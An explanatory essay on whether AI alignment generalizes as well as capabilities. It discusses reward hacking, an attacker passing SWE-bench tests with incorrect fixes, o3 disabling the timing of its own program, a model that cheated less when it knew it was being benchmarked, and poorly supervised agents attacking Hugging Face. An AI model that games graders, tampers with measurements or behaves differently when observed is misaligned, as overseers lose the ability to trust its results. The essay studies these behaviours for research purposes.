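In *Some Reasons Alignment Doesn't Generalise Well*, Goodfire researcher Bushnaq argues that capabilities survive bad training because they help with almost any task. A training environment is never quite what its designers think it is, because it has mislabeled data, bugs and strategies nobody considered. If a company means to train a model on weather data but accidentally gives it the Spanish Wikipedia, the model will be worse at weather than intended, but it may still know more than before. If a video game used for training is harder to control than expected, the model may still get better at keeping track of a long task.

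Good values don't have this advantage. Bushnaq imagines an AI with humanlike empathy that spends part of its training wondering whether it should be solving endless mathematics problems. A less thoughtful system would finish more problems and earn more reward. An AI that sincerely held the values in its constitution would also turn down some opportunities to raise its score, so training would favor one that took them. METR similarly says that aligned models are unlikely to use exploits, so faulty tasks put them at a disadvantage.

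The size of this disadvantage is uncertain. The example of the empathetic AI is speculative, and OpenAI's training in good conduct also improved its model's coding, so good conduct and high scores don't always conflict. They clearly do when a model can pass a test only by cheating, but developers can remove many such tasks.

Bushnaq also argues that deceiving a supervisor can make a model smarter if the deception takes skill. This counters the claim that cheating teaches nothing, but only when the grader is hard to fool. A model learns almost nothing from writing out the answers to three visible tests, but beating a better test suite takes more work. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that tried to pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect bug fixes. It succeeded on 18.4% of the sampled tasks with one attempt and on 28.5% when it could keep revising. Reading test code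 closely and learning from failed attempts also help in honest programming.

The two sides may therefore both be right about different graders. A model trained with an easily fooled grader learns to cheat and not much else. If the grader is hard to fool, the model learns real skills even by exploiting the grader's remaining flaws, but training then rewards more sophisticated cheating.

### Measuring competence and measuring alignment

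Developers can improve only what they can measure, and competence is usually easier to measure than alignment. A model has to find a proof to get a sound proof checker to accept a difficult theorem. But a capable model could pass a test of its values by working out what the developers want to see. In the discussion that led to his essay, Bushnaq argued that such a model would have to understand their wishes but would not have to care about them.

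The knowledge of human values that Millidge emphasizes can make a model better at following those values and also better at pretending to. Claude Fable 5.2, which cheated less when told it was in a benchmark, may be an example of such pretending.

People object to bad behavior, and developers train models on their judgments, so alignment gets some of the feedback that beliefs get from reality. But the training signal is the recorded judgment, which can differ from what the person would have wanted with more information. Tests of competence are also only proxies. However, a program that doesn't work tends to cause trouble later even if it passed its tests, while a model that seems honest may cause no visible trouble until it has a reason to be dishonest.

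METR applies this difference to AI research. Capabilities researchers can measure how well a new model design predicts data or how fast a program runs. Alignment research has fewer measures that are as reliable. If AI systems take over more research and keep exploiting weak measures, their capabilities research could remain useful while their alignment research only looked useful. METR considers this the most plausible way for reward hacking by released models to cause problems directly.

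Even robust measures have to be protected from tampering. METR gives running time as an example of a robust measure, but it also found o3 disabling the timing of its own program. Anyone who used that program would soon notice that it wasn't fast, whereas a bad alignment proposal could go unnoticed for much longer, as Wentworth fears. METR's argument also concerns how useful AI research would be. Even if a system's capabilities generalized no further than its alignment, alignment research could still fall behind because its results are harder to check.

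### Supervision and independent learning

Byrnes tries to reconcile the two theses by asking how closely people supervise the system. The alignment-further thesis is most plausible when people take part in nearly every step. If the work reveals a new option, they can say what they think of it before the system acts, and the system can ask them when it is unsure. Byrnes thinks many optimists have this arrangement in mind because people were using language models this way when he wrote in January 2025.

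Byrnes is much less confident about a system that learns independently by generating ideas, selecting the ones that make sense, and building on them. He compares this to locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They would come out knowing more mathematics, even though nobody had taught them. An AI that could do this in every field would keep discovering options that its training had never covered. Experiments and consistency checks would correct its beliefs, but nothing comparable would correct its motives.

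Byrnes thought the models available in early 2025 couldn't do this to any significant degree. They could generate ideas and judge them fairly well, but what they worked out didn't accumulate beyond the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once.

Long-running coding agents fall between the two cases. Some users read every change an agent makes, but in the sessions Transluce studied, the user often saw only a summary. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked for days with little effective supervision. Work like this mostly doesn't meet the condition that makes plausible the claim that alignment generalizes further than capabilities.

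It is less clear whether these agents learn independently. A released model's parameters normally don't change while it works, but the Hugging Face agents built on one another's discoveries through shared messages and files, so knowledge accumulated outside any one agent's context window. They were bad at discarding false ideas, though, such as their belief in a check that didn't exist, which leaves them some way short of Byrnes's mathematicians.

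Reinforcement learning comes closer in one respect, because the changes to the model's parameters accumulate. The grader has the same role as the mathematicians' own judgment in Byrnes's example, so a faulty grader can lead the model to learn more and more exploits. But this learning still depends on tasks and checks that developers supply.

Closer supervision would help only if the supervisors could judge what they saw. A person who approves every step of a program without understanding it is still a weak grader. Byrnes's reconciliation therefore depends partly on Millidge's claim that judging is easy, and it works better for tasks where people can check each step.

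### Bad grading and failing motives

The prediction about much more capable models (premise 4) needs different evidence. Most cases of reward hacking show that a grader was easy to fool. They count against the claim that grading is easy, although Millidge expected strong optimization against a weak grader to go wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares also claim that motives that seem good will fail when capabilities extend far beyond training. To test that, researchers need a model that behaved well before its capabilities grew.

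In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, character-trained models cheated far less after coding training with tests they couldn't edit than after training with exploitable graders. Practice at coding therefore weakened their restraint much less than rewards for cheating did. But such short training adds little capability compared with the change Soares has in mind. The o3 checkpoints went through more training, and their preference for the grader grew, but their skill and their exposure to rewards increased together, so it is hard to say which was responsible.

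In a discussion with readers of his review, Byrnes says that observing current language models can't settle the argument about motives, because the change he worries about hasn't happened yet. This means that current models neither refute the pessimists' prediction by behaving well nor confirm it by reward hacking.

Byrnes sees a pattern in human history that resembles reward hacking. As people gained more control over their surroundings, they invented things such as television and social media that satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in their ancestors' world. He notes that individuals often resist such things, as when someone doesn't want to take cocaine. The drift toward them shows up over many generations, as new options become available. By analogy, a model might avoid every exploit it knows about and still use one it discovers later. Current hacks make this a little more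 plausible because models have found shortcuts their developers hadn't thought of, but most of those models had probably already learned to look for shortcuts.

A better test would take a model that reliably avoids exploits and train it for much longer on tasks with sound checkers, such as formal proofs in Lean. At regular intervals, researchers could test the model on unfamiliar coding tasks that contain exploits. If it cheated more as it became more capable, faulty grading in the added training couldn't be the reason, and the pessimists would have evidence that growing capability can weaken restraint on its own. If it still avoided exploits after large gains in capability, that would suggest that bad scoring caused much of the cheating seen so far.
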